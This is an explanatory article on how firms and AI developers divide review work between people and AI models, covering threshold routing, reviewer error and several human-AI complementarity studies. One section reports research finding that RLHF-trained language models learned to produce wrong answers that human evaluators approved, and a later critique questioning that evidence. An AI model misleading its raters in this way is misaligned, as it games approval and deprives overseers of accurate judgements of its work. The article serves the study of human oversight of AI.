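In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) work out which cases a firm should send to people if it can pay for only a limited number of reviews. The classifier gives each case a probability p of belonging to a category, such as "accurate". The firm sets two thresholds for p. People decide the cases that fall between them, and the classifier decides the rest.

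The framework assumes that the probabilities are well calibrated and that reviewers never make mistakes. Without a review, the classifier picks the more likely answer and is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. A perfect reviewer removes this risk, so a review helps most at p = 0.5, where the risk is highest. To maximize overall accuracy, the firm should start with the cases closest to 0.5 and work outwards until its budget runs out.

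If reviewers are wrong with probability e, the formula becomes

gain from a review = (smaller of p and 1 − p) − e

| Probability that the sentence is accurate | Gain with a perfect reviewer | Gain with a reviewer who is right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 points | 25 points |
| 0.60 | 40 points | 15 points |
| 0.75 | 25 points | 0 |
| 0.90 | 10 points | −15 points |
| 0.99 | 1 point | −24 points |

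The cases closest to 0.5 are still the best ones to review, but a larger budget no longer always helps. Each additional review adds at least a little accuracy if reviewers are perfect, but if they are right 75% of the time, the firm should review only cases between 0.25 and 0.75, even if it has money left. The DeepMind data show a similar limit, with accuracy highest at a cutoff around 0.62 and routing no longer beating the AI alone from 0.74 upwards.

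Real reviewers' error rates also depend on the kind of case. In the DeepMind study, people were less accurate on the doubtful sentences than on the rest, so the firm should measure reviewers' accuracy on the kind of case it plans to send them.

A firm can still learn from reviews outside these limits if it doesn't let one reviewer overrule the classifier. Suppose p is 0.9 and a reviewer who is right 75% of the time says the sentence is inaccurate. The odds that it is accurate fall from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, so the classifier is still probably right. A second objection would make the odds even, and a third would mean the classifier is probably wrong. If reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, the firm needs more objections to reach the same odds.

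### When training rewards answers that look right

So far, the AI's errors have not depended on what reviewers can detect, but they can if developers train the model on people's approval, as they often do with chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. If raters approve wrong answers that look right, training could make those more common too.

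*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this with two small language models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. After training, the evaluators approved the models' output more often, although it was hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong outputs they accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the reading task, from 47% to 70% in another, and from 30% to 48% for programs.

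Readers had little chance to check an answer properly, because the passages were about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long and most people would need far more than three minutes to read one. Wen and colleagues also trained the programming model without people's ratings. After noticing that people mostly judged programs with simple tests, they rewarded programs that passed two such tests.

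Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code and found a more serious problem. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially likely to reward bad answers. When they corrected these bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. In their summary on the discussion site LessWrong, they add that they don't dispute the general idea that training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them. The 2024 figures are therefore poor evidence of how large the effect is in practice, but the risk remains plausible.

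Developers can also use one model to point out another's mistakes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe models that OpenAI trained to critique code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred these critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

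However, the critics sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, but reported fewer false ones. The contractors therefore contributed mainly by removing false alarms, which requires judging a reported bug rather than finding one.

### Lay raters beside newer models

Lay raters still get some questions right that newer models get wrong, but studies from 2026 found little or no gain from combining the two. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people and GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, answered the same questions. On one set of factual questions, the people's majority answer was right 82% of the time and the model's answer 98%. On a set that required web searches, the figures were 69% and 87%.

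The researchers left out the first set, where the model made almost no errors, and tested routing on 952 questions from the other eight. Routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, or about four more correct answers, which could easily be chance. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so perfect routing could have reached about 78%. But the model's confidence didn't identify these questions well, and on tasks about detecting deception it was no better than chance at predicting the model's errors.

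Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a larger potential gain from dividing the work, partly because they chose tasks on which AI models still made many mistakes. Their 416 lay raters answered 3,957 questions on subjects such as facts, bias and unsafe plans by AI agents. The majority answer of three raters was right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right on 78.0%. Always choosing correctly between Sonnet and Google's Gemini would have given about 75%, so people were right on more of the questions Sonnet got wrong than Gemini was.

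In practice, Shi and colleagues couldn't tell when to trust people. They tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and answer source. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than the better of people alone and the AI alone.

Help from the AI made people's mistakes more like the AI's. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 37% without help to 21% when they saw three possible answers from Sonnet. The effect was especially large on factual questions that required a web search, where the suggestions lowered people's overall accuracy by 26 points. The version of Sonnet that made the suggestions couldn't search the web, but people working without help may have. The researchers can't show that they assigned people to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups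 may explain part of the results.

The number of raters can also distort such comparisons. In one set of questions, the unaided group had about seven ratings per question because older data was included, while the groups with help had about three. The extra ratings made unaided people look better than they were until Shi and colleagues removed the older ones.

Lay raters were most useful on some questions about deception. In a separate test, a language model read each question and assigned it to either people or GPT-5.4-mini. On questions about whether an AI had lied, this method was about five points more accurate than using GPT-5.4-mini alone, though giving every question to people would have been more accurate still. On questions about different cultures, it was about seven points less accurate than GPT-5.4-mini alone. The researchers had based the instructions for assigning questions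 on where people did well in an earlier study, and those patterns didn't hold reliably on the new tasks.
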